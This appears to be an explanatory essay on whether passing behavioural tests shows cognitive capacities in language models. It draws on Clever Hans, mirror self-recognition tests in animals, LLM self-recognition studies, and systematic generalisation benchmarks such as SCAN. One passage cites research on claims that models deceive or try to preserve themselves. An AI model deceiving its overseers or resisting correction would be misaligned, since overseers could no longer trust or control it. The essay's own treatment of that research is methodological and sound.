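# Whether passing a behavioural test establishes a cognitive capacity in language models

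## What a passed test is evidence for

In a behavioural test, examiners score only what the subject does or says, not how it arrives at the answer. Psychologists depend on such tests for infants and animals, who cannot describe their own thinking. Researchers now give many of the same tests, or close copies, to language models, and the models pass a good number of them. Researchers disagree about whether a pass shows that the model has the ability in question, and most of the disagreement is about what else could have produced the pass.

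A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numerical weights) that developers train to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights, over an enormous body of writing, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then usually train the network further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term somewhat more broadly, to include systems that process images, computer code and tool commands. It also distinguishes the model from its harness, the surrounding software that writes the model's prompts, tracks its state and calls outside tools. A test score can therefore reflect the performance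 of the model alone or of the model and harness together.

### Terms

A test's target capacity is the cognitive ability its designers want to detect. A rival explanation is an account of how a subject could pass without that capacity. For a written addition exam, rival explanations include copying from a neighbour and memorising the answer sheet.

A language model may pass a test because its training data contains the test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. This seems to happen rather often, according to Melanie Mitchell in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her write-up of a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. She also lists another possible explanation, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval: the exact question isn't in the training data, but the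 model interpolates an answer from similar questions and answers that are. Deleting every copied item removes contamination but doesn't address approximate retrieval.

Failures need as much care as passes, because what a system does under particular test conditions (its performance) can fall short of what it is able to do (its competence). Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give the example of dogs and hidden objects. In the older task, an experimenter put a reward in a movable container, moved the container out of sight, left the reward in the new place and showed the dog that the container was empty. Dogs did badly, and the early studies concluded that they cannot keep track of objects they no longer see. Later work found that the dogs were tracking the container, and several other tasks now suggest that they do have the ability. Language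 models can likewise fail at long arithmetic because of how the numbers are presented. A model receives a common number such as 99 as one token and a long number as several, and the way "100,100,100 + 999,999" is split into tokens interferes with the sum. Splitting numbers from right to left can greatly improve the answers. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of missing such an obstacle and reading the failure as a lack of competence.

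Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. A test of analogies has construct validity to the extent that its scores predict how well the subject reasons by analogy in general.

### What "has the capacity" can mean

Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model can add, because they mean different things by it.

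The claim that a language model can add may mean only that it reliably gives the right totals. In that case, passing tests across a wide enough range of conditions is sufficient evidence, though much depends on how wide the range is. The claim may also mean that the model contains a certain kind of process, such as one that works column by column and carries digits, rather than a store of memorised sums. Behaviour is only indirect evidence for this, because quite different processes can give the same answers to every question asked so far.

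In ordinary talk, most people probably have a looser meaning in mind, one that covers a group of related abilities. Someone who can add can normally also see that 48 and 57 do not make 900, count out change and notice when a waiter has charged for the same dish twice. Because these abilities usually occur together in people, a short exam can serve as evidence for all of them, but they may not occur together in a new kind of subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about language. It recounts that both Descartes and Turing treated conversation as important evidence of thought, and says that language models disrupt the practical link between fluent language and the other capacities that used to come with it.

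How much a passed test shows depends on what "cognitive capacity" means. A pass is direct evidence that the system behaves correctly, and weaker evidence about its inner process or related abilities. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), which concerns claims that a model deceives or tries to preserve itself, recommends labelling every headline claim as behavioural, functional or causal-mechanistic, and writing down two to five other explanations of the same behaviour.

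### Clever Hans

Listing the other explanations is harder than it sounds, as a Berlin horse shows. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited his horse Hans daily in a courtyard and charged nothing. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He also appeared to read, know the calendar and name musical tones.

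The obvious rival explanation was fraud, but there was good evidence against it. Schillings, a well-known zoologist and traveller who had arrived a sceptic, got correct answers from the horse while von Osten was away. In September a commission of thirteen men investigated whether the questioner was helping the horse on purpose, and reported that no tricks were involved. It believed that unintentional signs of the familiar kinds were excluded too. The commission did not say that Hans could think, but many people took its report to mean that. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who then directed a longer investigation, told a newspaper reporter that the commission had not ruled out unintentional signs of some unfamiliar kind.

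Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1907) describes the control that settled the matter. He and his colleagues asked the same questions twice, once when the questioner knew the answer and once when nobody present did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the totals. With numerals on cards, he got 8% right when nobody present knew the answer and 98% when the questioner did.

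Both explanations, that the horse could add and that it took its cue from the questioner, predicted its successes in the courtyard equally well. They predict different results only when the questioner doesn't know the answer, in which case a horse that can add should do about as well as before and one that relies on cues should fail. A discriminating test is one on which the target capacity and a named rival predict different results. None of the hundreds of successful exhibitions had been a test of this kind.

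Pfungst next used blinders to find out which sense was involved. Hans got 89% right in the 56 trials where he could certainly see the questioner and 6% in the 35 where he certainly could not. He wore the blinders in both sets of trials, so discomfort cannot explain the drop. An earlier attempt had used smaller blinders, and observers often could not tell whether Hans had peered round them. In that attempt he scored 24% when he clearly could not see the questioner and 72% in the doubtful trials. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as blind ones and concluded that Hans did not need his eyes. A control condition can therefore also mislead if the examiner wrongly believes that it holds.

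Hans was responding to small movements by the questioner. He began to tap when the questioner leaned forward to watch the hoof, and he stopped when the questioner's head jerked up, unintentionally, at the expected number. Pfungst then used these cues to produce wrong answers deliberately. He told Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind had similar results. They are arguably better evidence than the control conditions, because they show that the cue was enough to set the answer, whatever the question.

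Stumpf, the best-informed sceptic, had considered the correct rival explanation, that the horse was responding to people's movements. But he thought a faint nasal whisper more likely, because he could not believe that a horse would see movements that an experienced circus manager had missed. Voudouris and colleagues see the same problem in image recognition. Networks matched or beat people at naming objects, but their accuracy collapsed when researchers made changes to the images that were too small for a person to notice. The networks had relied mostly on superficial features such as texture, which few researchers had thought to control for.

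### The worth of a pass in numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes the philosopher Julian Reiss's view that support for a claim about an animal mind depends on how many alternatives the evidence has eliminated and how credible those alternatives were. We can state this relationship exactly using probability.

Suppose that there are only two possible explanations of a pass. Either the subject has the capacity (call this C), or it uses some trick (A) that the designers had in mind and built the test to catch. Each starts with a probability of 1/2. A subject with the capacity passes nine times in ten, the tenth time being a lapse of performance, and a subject with the trick passes once in ten. Bayes' rule weights each explanation by how probable it made the result:

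$$P(C \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.90$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a pass given the capacity (C) divided by its probability given the rival (A), here 0.9/0.1 = 9. A pass therefore multiplies the odds on C against A by nine. The test's length and impressiveness matter only if they change this ratio.

Now add a second rival, B, which nobody had considered and which also passes nine times in ten. All three start at 1/3:

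$$P(C \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9/3}{0.9/3 + 0.1/3 + 0.9/3} \approx 0.47$$

The same test, with the same result, now leaves the capacity slightly less likely than not. A pass would be no evidence for the capacity if A was never credible for this subject, just as a program that receives typed questions has no face to watch. Only B and C would then remain, at 1/2 each. Since both pass at 0.9, the probability of C after a pass would still be 1/2, and a thousand more passes on similar items would not change it.

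Stronger evidence comes from an item that a B-type subject would probably fail. Suppose a subject with the capacity passes a control item with probability 0.9, and a B-type subject passes it with probability 0.3. A pass would raise the probability of C from 0.50 to 0.75, and a failure would instead lower it to about 0.13. Philosophers call a test severe when a claim would probably fail it if the claim were false, so this item is only moderately severe. Passing a second item with the same probabilities would raise the probability of C to 0.90, provided that the two items are independent. Independence here means that whatever helps a B-type subject pass one item gives it no extra help on the other.

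Performance limits reduce the 0.9, which is the probability that a subject with the capacity passes. If an awkward test format reduces it to 0.5, a failure lowers C from 0.50 to about 0.36 in the simple comparison with A. With the original 0.9, a failure would have lowered C to 0.10. The dogs' failures with the container were likewise weaker evidence than they looked.

The even starting odds are a simplification, and people who study animals have argued for a century about which explanations should start with higher odds. One tradition, Morgan's Canon, prefers explanations that appeal to "lower" faculties, which in practice has often meant associative learning (the strengthening of links between stimuli, actions and rewards). Its defenders can argue that associative learning is simple and very widespread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the replies that it is often unclear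 which of two explanations is simpler, and that associative learning will look more widespread than it is if researchers credit it whenever the data fit both accounts. This debate matters less than its length suggests, because the starting odds don't affect whether a test can discriminate between two explanations. If C starts at 0.2 and A at 0.8, a single pass still raises C to 0.69. If C starts at 0.2 and B at 0.8, C stays at 0.2 because the test doesn't discriminate between them.

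The calculation also requires sceptics to state the probability of a pass under B before the result comes in. In the debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others know or merely follow learned rules about behaviour, some philosophers objected that the rule account "predicts" each new finding only after someone has discovered it, by adding a rule to fit. If sceptics set the probability at 0.9 after every pass, no pass can count against their account, so its survival is not evidence for it.

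### Two ways for a test to lose force

A test that rules out one rival explanation can still lose force when someone finds another. Mitchell recounts a case from research on infants. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden circle with eyes fail to climb a hill. A triangle then pushed it up, and in a separate episode a square pushed it down. Almost all the babies reached for the helper. The experimenters ran controls for simple preferences, such as a liking for upward movement. In 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping episodes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering episodes, the babies preferred the hinderer, and when both episodes had a bounce, the choices split evenly. The original paper's first author replied in 2015 that details of the new version might have hidden the circle's goal from the babies. A replication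 across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, then found no significant preference for the helper, which undercuts the original finding and both explanations of it.

With a language model, the whole set of rival explanations may need replacing. Psychologists design human tests around the ways people go wrong or get lucky, and calibrate them on human populations. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) concludes that a model's score on such a test does not by itself justify attributing a human trait to the model. The same test may have a likelihood ratio of nine against the rival explanations that are credible for a person but near one against those that are credible for a model. The most obvious rival explanation for a model is imitation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), discussing tests for consciousness, points out that nobody supposes an animal learned its pain behaviour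 by copying creatures in pain. A language model, however, did learn from the records of creatures that have the capacities being tested.

The other route is alteration. The rival stays the same, but someone takes a system of the rival kind that fails as expected, and trains, prompts or extends it until it passes. Suppose that after Pfungst had finished, a trainer had drilled Hans on fifty written sums until he tapped each total at the sight of the card, with no person in view. Hans would then have passed the condition that he actually failed 28 times out of 31. If the drill had only taught him a new trick, the pass probability under A would have risen from 0.1 to about 0.9, and the likelihood ratio would have fallen from nine to about one for any horse that may have had the same training.

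Neither development overturns the old result. In the calculation with three explanations, A still drops from 0.33 to 0.05, and the odds on C against A are nine to one whether or not B is included. The commission of 1904 found no tricks, and Pfungst's discovery gave no reason to doubt that finding. Stumpf still thought that von Osten was probably no fraud. Likewise, if a horse certainly never had the drill, whatever evidence its pass gave against A still stands. The mistake is to use that evidence to answer a different question, as the newspaper readers did when they went from "no tricks" to "the horse can think".

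### Imitated or installed

The probabilities depend on whether the drill taught the horse just a new trick. If the horse has memorised fifty pairs of cards and tap counts, it is imitating addition and will fail on a fifty-first sum. If, after fifty sums, it also gets new ones right, in other handwriting and with larger numbers, then the training seems to have taught it addition, or something close to it. The drilled horse then belongs under C, and its pass doesn't count against the test. The pass probability for A stays at 0.1 and the test keeps its likelihood ratio of nine, but we have to give up the belief that a horse cannot learn to add.

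Altering a system until it passes is not yet evidence for or against the test. The origin of the ability doesn't settle the matter either, since children also learn sums by drill. A history of imitation makes B more credible at the outset for a language model than for an animal, but it doesn't tell us how well B explains results on items unlike anything in the training text. Those items matter because imitation and capacity should produce different results on them.

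The answer also depends on what "has the capacity" means. If it means only reliable behaviour, then an imitation that never breaks down has the capacity, even if it is just a stored list with an answer to every possible question. If it means a kind of inner process, there is reason to look inside. If it means a cluster of related abilities, the natural check is a neighbouring task that was not drilled, such as asking a horse that learned written sums which of two heaps of carrots is larger. The real Hans failed a much easier check, when Pfungst tested him on the kindergarten counting frame that von Osten had used to train him. The questioner turned his back, somebody pushed a few balls to one side, and Hans had to tap how many. In eight trials he never got it right until the questioner had looked.

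## The mirror test and the pigeons trained to pass it

Many animals treat their reflection as another animal. Siamese fighting fish attack it, and chickens eat more in front of a mirror, as they do around other chickens. The psychologist Gordon Gallup wondered whether an animal given enough time with a mirror might realise it was looking at itself. His 1970 experiment became the standard test of self-recognition in animals. Eleven years later, three researchers trained pigeons to pass it.

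### Gallup's mark test

Gallup kept each of four young chimpanzees alone with a full-length mirror for ten days, 80 hours in all. At first they called to the reflection and threatened it, as they would a strange chimpanzee. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to look at themselves, grooming parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see, picking food from their teeth, blowing bubbles and making faces. This looked like self-recognition, but Gallup recalls in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977) that he worried his impressions would not convince anyone else, so he added a stricter test.

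Gallup anaesthetised each chimpanzee and painted one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear with a red dye. He had tried the dye on his own skin to check that it had no smell and could not be felt. After the animals recovered, he watched them for half an hour without a mirror and saw them touch a marked spot only once. He then brought the mirror back for half an hour, and each chimpanzee touched its marks between 4 and 10 times. Some of them looked at the fingers they had used, or smelled them.

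The half hour without the mirror shows that the chimpanzees were not simply feeling or smelling the dye. Gallup also anaesthetised and marked two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They never touched the marks, and behaved as though they had met another chimpanzee. He designed the test to rule out the possibility that an animal takes its reflection for another animal, because a chimpanzee that did so would have no particular reason to touch its own eyebrow when it saw a red one in the mirror.

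Three species of macaque went through the same procedure and failed. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito report that after three weeks with a mirror, the macaques still treated the reflection as another monkey and did not use it to investigate the marks. Gallup later gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours of exposure to a mirror, and it failed too.

The 1970 paper called the chimpanzees' performance "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form" (quoted in Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror*). This claims much more than the test can support. If we rule out that the chimpanzee sees a stranger, the test shows that it connects the reflection with its own body, but not whether it needs a concept of itself to do that.

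Some psychologists doubted even that the mirror test showed self-recognition. In 1995 Cecilia Heyes concluded that there was still no convincing evidence of self-recognition in animals. One alternative explanation involved the anaesthetic used when the animals were marked. Chimpanzees often touch their faces anyway, and Gallup always introduced the mirror second, when more of the drug had worn off, so they may have touched the marks more because they were more awake. When another researcher marked a chimpanzee and an orangutan during ordinary sleep, they touched the marks no more with a mirror than without one. Gallup's two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror provide some evidence against this explanation, since they had the same anaesthetic and ignored the dye. But there were only two of them, and they were occupied with their reflections, which they seemed to take for another chimpanzee.

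### What the pigeons learned

Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner published their pigeon experiment in 1981. They were behaviourists, who explain what an animal does by its history of rewards rather than by inner mental states. On their account, passing the mark test takes two habits, touching spots on one's own body and using a mirror to find things. They had no doubt that Gallup's chimpanzees had acquired both before the test. So they trained both habits in pigeons, which few people would credit with a self-concept.

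*The Self-Concept and Other Daemons* (Epstein and Koerner, 1986) describes ten days of training with three pigeons. With no mirror present, the experimenters stuck blue dots, one at a time, on parts of each bird's body that it could see. They rewarded pecks at the dots with food until the bird would search its body for a dot and peck it, which pigeons don't ordinarily do.

In separate mirror training, the experimenters first rewarded pecks at blue dots on the walls and floor of the chamber. They then flashed the dots briefly and rewarded the bird for pecking where a dot had been. Finally, they flashed a dot only while the bird was facing the mirror, so it had to turn round and peck the place where it had seen the dot only in reflection. Each bird spent less than 15 hours with the mirror in total, and none ever saw a dot on its own body while the mirror was there.

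The experimenters put a blue dot on each pigeon's breast and a white bib round its neck. The dot was just visible in the mirror below the bib when the bird stood upright, but the bib dropped over it when the bird lowered its head to look. During three minutes without the mirror, no bird pecked at the dot. When the experimenters uncovered the mirror, each bird walked up to it and within seconds began to bob and peck at the part of the bib that hid the dot. Three observers, scoring videotapes, counted 29 such responses from the three birds in three minutes. One bird also wore the bib with no dot beneath it and made no such responses.

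This was more than ten times the rate Gallup had reported for chimpanzees. The comparison doesn't mean much, because the experimenters had just spent days rewarding the birds for pecking blue dots. A better point is that none of the birds turned round. Epstein (1985) argues in *On the Columban Simulations* that they would have done so if the mirror had merely set them searching for dots in general, since nearly all the dots they had seen in training had appeared behind them.

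The 1981 paper concluded that nobody should attribute the birds' behaviour to "self-awareness". In *On Pigeons and People*, Epstein (1981) considers three readings: the mark test may be a poor index of a self-concept, pigeons may have a self-concept too, or "self-concept" may not be a useful scientific category. He favours the third because he thinks the term distracts researchers from the causes of the behaviour. But the experiment gives no reason to prefer the third reading to the first. A behaviourist would have rejected the category before the experiment, and someone who accepts it can respond to the result by looking for a better test.

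### Attempts to repeat the result

*Sneaking a peek* (Ünver et al., 2017) lists three reports of failure to reproduce the pigeon result, from 1982, 1986 and 1994. The 1982 report involved two pigeons, and the experimenters gave up on one after trying to train it for nearly a year. Epstein and Koerner argue, reasonably, that this shows a problem with the training, not that a trained pigeon fails the test. They add that one of the 1982 experimenters told them he had no doubt about the original result.

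Some attempts have succeeded. Epstein and Koerner report that Cheney got positive results from all four of his pigeons in 1984, with fairly inexperienced trainers. In *Self-recognition in pigeons revisited* (Uchino and Watanabe, 2014), pigeons also passed after training. So the effect seems real but sensitive to how well the training goes. No pigeon is known to have passed without training.

### Whether training history matters

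Nobody trained the chimpanzees, so their success on the mirror test may seem a different kind of evidence from the pigeons'. Epstein and Koerner reply that animals learn constantly without a teacher, and that the chimpanzees had a far richer learning history than the pigeons.

The pigeon experiment suggests that an animal with only the two habits can have a high probability of passing. There is no obvious reason why this probability should depend on whether the animal got equally strong habits from a trainer or by itself. The probability that a particular animal has only the two habits is a separate matter. It is close to one for the pigeons, because the experimenters trained the habits into them. It is lower for an untrained chimpanzee, though nobody knows by how much.

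If the rival explanation is that the animal has two habits and nothing more, training history changes how likely that explanation was before the test, but not the likelihood ratio. If the rival is the vaguer claim that the animal has no self-concept, training history does change the likelihood ratio, because an untrained animal without a self-concept would seldom have both habits and so would seldom pass. The two calculations are equivalent. In both, a pass by an untrained animal is better evidence for a self-concept, and how much better depends on how easily an animal without one would pick up the habits.

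Monkeys are hard for the behaviourists to explain. In a 1928 study, a macaque that saw a person make a threatening movement in the mirror turned round to face the person. In one of Gallup's later experiments, rhesus monkeys touched dye on their own stomachs, which they could see directly, and an infant repeatedly groomed the mark on its mother's eyebrow, but none of them touched the mark on its own eyebrow. Monkeys thus seem capable of something close to both habits, yet they fail the mark test. Those observations come from different animals, but other researchers trained two pigtail macaques to reach for food using only a mirror and then gave them the mark test. One of them scratched the dye on its chest once.

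Either the two habits are not enough to pass the test, or they need to be very strong. The pigeons had long practice at pecking exactly the kind of dot that appeared in the test, while the macaques had little reason to care about the dye. If pigeons lack a self-concept, their success shows that an animal can pass without one, but not that chimpanzees passed the same way. In *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*, a short address with the same title as the later chapter, Epstein (1982) concedes that a history that produces human-like behaviour in pigeons isn't necessarily what produces it in humans.

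The pigeons went beyond their training by extending their use of the mirror from the walls to their own bodies. They had learned a real but narrow skill. Epstein and Koerner themselves note that the birds acquired only one telltale sign of self-awareness. The chimpanzees had shown several before Gallup marked them, and nobody had rewarded them for making faces. Their behaviour during those ten days at the mirror is arguably better evidence about whether they had a self-concept than the test that followed.

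Training can also have effects beyond the trained skill. In *Mirror-Induced Self-Directed Behaviors in Rhesus Monkeys after Visual-Somatosensory Training*, Chang and colleagues (2015) sat rhesus monkeys in front of a mirror and shone a laser on their faces that was strong enough to irritate. After some weeks, the monkeys touched facial marks that they could see but not feel. Five of the seven also spontaneously used the mirror to explore parts of their bodies that they normally could not see, which untrained monkeys did not do. Critics say that such training only conditions an animal to respond to a mark, which may well explain the touching but is a weaker explanation of the exploring, because the monkeys were not trained to explore.

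### The cleaner wrasse

The next challenge came from an untrained animal, the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. In *If a Fish Can Pass the Mark Test, What Are the Implications for Consciousness and Self-Awareness Testing in Animals?*, Kohda and colleagues (2019) injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, where the fish could see it only in a mirror. Fish have no hands to touch a mark with, so the researchers looked for fish scraping their throats against a surface. Three of the four fish did. They did not respond to a transparent mark, or to a coloured mark without a mirror.

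Critics objected that the mark looked like a parasite, so the fish might scrape by reflex when they saw it, even if they thought it was on another fish. They also suspected that the injection itched. In response, Kohda's group reported in 2022 that 14 new fish had all scraped, but only when the mirror was present. They did not scrape when they saw another fish with the same mark, which is good evidence against the reflex. The itch is harder to rule out, because fish given a deeper injection scraped without a mirror, which shows that irritation can cause the behaviour. The shallow marks may have caused an itch too faint to make the fish scrape until they also saw the mark. Even so, a fish that connects a faint itch on its own throat with a spot in the mirror has to some extent matched the reflection to its body.

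Blue and green marks produced no scraping. The response may be specific to parasites and have little to do with the self. Or the fish may recognise themselves but not care about a blue spot, which would make this a failure of performance. In 2023 the same group reported that fish that had passed the mark test stopped attacking photographs of themselves but still attacked photographs of strangers. They also didn't attack a composite of their own face on a stranger's body. A reaction to parasites doesn't explain these results, and matching movements doesn't either, because a photograph doesn't move.

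The primatologist Frans de Waal has proposed treating self-recognition as a matter of degree. In a comment in Zimmer's *Monkeys in the Mirror and the Nature of Science*, he traces the idea to his group's work on capuchin monkeys, which fail the mark test but do not seem to mistake their reflection for a stranger. They respond differently to the reflection than to another monkey, familiar or not. Similarly, a mirror inhibits pigeons' feeding more than the presence of another pigeon does. De Waal applied the same view to the wrasse in 2019, and doubted that its scraping put it on a level with apes.

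If he is right, failing the mark test doesn't show that an animal mistakes its reflection for a stranger, and two animals that pass may still differ a great deal. The test has only two results, pass and fail, so it cannot measure differences of degree. Kohda's photographs and the capuchin comparison are more useful for that, because they show how an animal treats its own image relative to other images.

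### Language models and their own text

Researchers have tried a loose analogue of the mirror test with language models by asking a model whether it wrote a given text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models pairs of texts, one written by the model itself and the other by a person or a different model. GPT-4 picked its own text 73.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, by training them further on 500 examples of the task, after which both scored above 90%.

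A rival explanation for the untrained result is that the model picks whichever text it rates as better. Davidson and colleagues (2024) found support for this in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. They asked ten models to pick out their own answers to questions that models had written for the purpose. None showed general or consistent self-recognition. The models tended to choose the answer they rated best, whoever had written it, and they largely agreed about which models wrote the best answers. A strong model could therefore do well on such a test just by choosing the better text. Pairing its text with a better one by another author would separate this preference from self-recognition.

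In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) studied the internal activity of a small model. The chat version could tell its own writing from human writing, but the version trained only to predict text could not. They suggest that the chat model had become familiar with its own kind of output during chat training. They also found a pattern of internal activity linked to correct judgments. By adding or removing this pattern, they could make the model identify other texts as its own or its own texts as someone else's, much as Pfungst could make Hans tap 14. This is better evidence than the scores alone because it identifies part of what produces the answer.

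Newer models have not clearly done better. *Know Thyself?* (Bai et al., 2025) tested ten models current that year on texts by all ten. Only four ever named themselves as the author of a text, and accuracy was rarely above chance. The models mostly guessed that a text came from the GPT or Claude families, whichever model had written it. A model can probably tell its own text from a person's more easily than from that of nine other models, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier results.

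The fine-tuned models are roughly comparable to the pigeons, since both were trained to pass the test. A model can learn to label its own writing from a few hundred examples, but a network trained to predict text should be good at telling styles apart, and its own style may be just one more to learn. A simple control would be to fine-tune the same model on 500 examples of another model's writing. If it learned to recognise that writing just as quickly and accurately, there would be little reason to call the original skill self-recognition.

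## Systematic generalisation and the neural networks altered to achieve it

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", without having to learn it separately. Cognitive scientists use the term systematicity for this link between the ability to understand or think one thing and the ability to understand or think others made of the same parts. In 1988 two critics of neural networks argued that this property shows the mind is not such a network. Thirty years later, other researchers based a test on the argument. Neural networks failed it badly, then passed after researchers changed the training.

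### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) compares memorising a phrase book with knowing a language. Someone who memorises a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that this is because speakers build sentences from words and phrases by rules, and a rule that allows "John" before the verb and "the girl" after it also allows the reverse.

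They think the same is true of thought. Nobody seems able to think that John loves the girl but unable to think that the girl loves John. They also doubt that many animals can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but can't learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger. The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. On this "classical" view, thinking is the manipulation of structured symbols, much as in a computer program.

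Connectionists instead model the mind as a neural network made of simple, linked units. One such network might represent John's love for the girl by activating three units, for John-as-lover, loving, and the-girl-as-loved. The unit for John-as-lover is no more closely related to a unit for John-as-loved than to any other unit, so the network could easily be able to represent John's love for the girl but not her love for him.

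Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could implement a symbol system, and that the brain may do so. This leaves connectionists with a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* (2009) restates. A network that can't explain systematic thought is an inadequate theory of the mind, while one that explains it by implementing a symbol system isn't an alternative to the classical theory.

### SCAN

The original argument relied on examples that most readers would find obvious, and it didn't include an experiment on people or networks. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a task called SCAN, in which a network translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. SCAN has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands. One of them is "jump opposite left after walk around left". "After" means that the second half comes first. "Walk around left"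 means turning left and walking, four times over. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice, to face backwards, and then jumping. The correct output is therefore:

LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, compress it into a list of numbers and produce the actions from that list. They trained 180 configurations on a random 80% of the commands, and the best got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. The test commands were new, but their parts had appeared in training in very similar combinations.

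In another experiment, the training set contained "jump" only on its own, but contained the other verbs both alone and in combinations such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". The test consisted of all the combinations with "jump". A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean should understand "jump twice", but the best network got 1.2% right.

This made SCAN a strongly discriminating test. If a learner that has the rules gets 99% of these items right, a single correct answer multiplies by about 80 the odds that it came from such a learner rather than from the best of the networks.

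The networks did much better when Lake and Baroni instead withheld the combinations of "turn left", with a best score of 90.3%. This is probably because the action of turning left still appeared in the training outputs for other commands, such as "walk left". In a typical run, one network made 45 mistakes, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn associated this kind of gap with phrase books. The network scored about 90%, so the pattern of errors can reveal an unsystematic learner that the score would obscure.

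Lake and Baroni considered whether the "jump" test was unfair, since a network has no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner with general rules should not need so many examples. The networks also did badly on commands that required longer action sequences than any in training, scoring 20.8% at best.

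Other researchers soon questioned the test or improved the networks. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but that their errors followed no pattern suggesting they had mastered any of the rules. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a redesigned recurrent network that also did substantially better.

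Lake and Baroni foresaw that some special-purpose mechanisms might solve SCAN without helping much on other problems. Passing SCAN would therefore be weak evidence that a network designed for it is systematic in general.

### Training on invented languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard network, a small transformer, and changed how they trained it. Most current language models are transformers, which let every word in the input influence the processing of every other word. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains the network on a long series of small invented languages.

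The main experiment used 100,000 generated training episodes, each with its own language. In every language, four words stood for single symbols and three stood for functions that repeated or rearranged symbols. In each episode, the network was given 14 worked examples and had to answer 10 new instructions, and training adjusted its weights to improve its answers. Because the words' meanings changed between episodes, the network could not succeed by memorising them and had to learn how to work out a new language from a few examples.

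The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on a language they had kept out of training. In this language "dax" is a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" triples the colour before it, so "dax fep" is red red red. "Wif blicket dax" is green red green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red. The correct answer to "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue green red green.

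For comparison, Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. The other 25 got 80.7% of the new instructions exactly right, and 72.5% of those whose answers were longer than any they had studied. Lake and Baroni trained ten networks, and the most systematic one scored 100% when it gave its most probable answer. When they instead sampled its answers from its output probabilities, it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer answers. A transformer of the same design that had only ordinary training on the 14 examples got no instructions right in any of ten runs.

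People and the network also made some of the same kinds of error. One was to translate each word into a single circle, as though "fep" were a colour, which accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's. Another was to keep the circles in the order of the words when "kiki" should have swapped them, which accounted for 23.3% of people's errors with that word and 13.8% of the network's.

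This resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained the network to make such errors. For 20% of the training questions, they replaced the correct answer with a word-by-word translation or with the output of a rule whose arguments they sometimes swapped. They chose 20% to match people's error rate. The network's score of 82.4% and its types of error therefore partly reflect what it learned to copy. The perfect score is more informative, since nobody had shown the network the answers for that language.

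On SCAN, a transformer with ordinary training got 0.7% of the "jump" combinations right, and one trained with MLC got 99.8%. On COGS, which requires translating English sentences into logical formulas, MLC scored 99.1% on the 18 item types that test new uses of words. But it scored 0% on the three types that test new sentence structures and on the SCAN commands that require longer action sequences than those in training.

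### Whether the network became systematic

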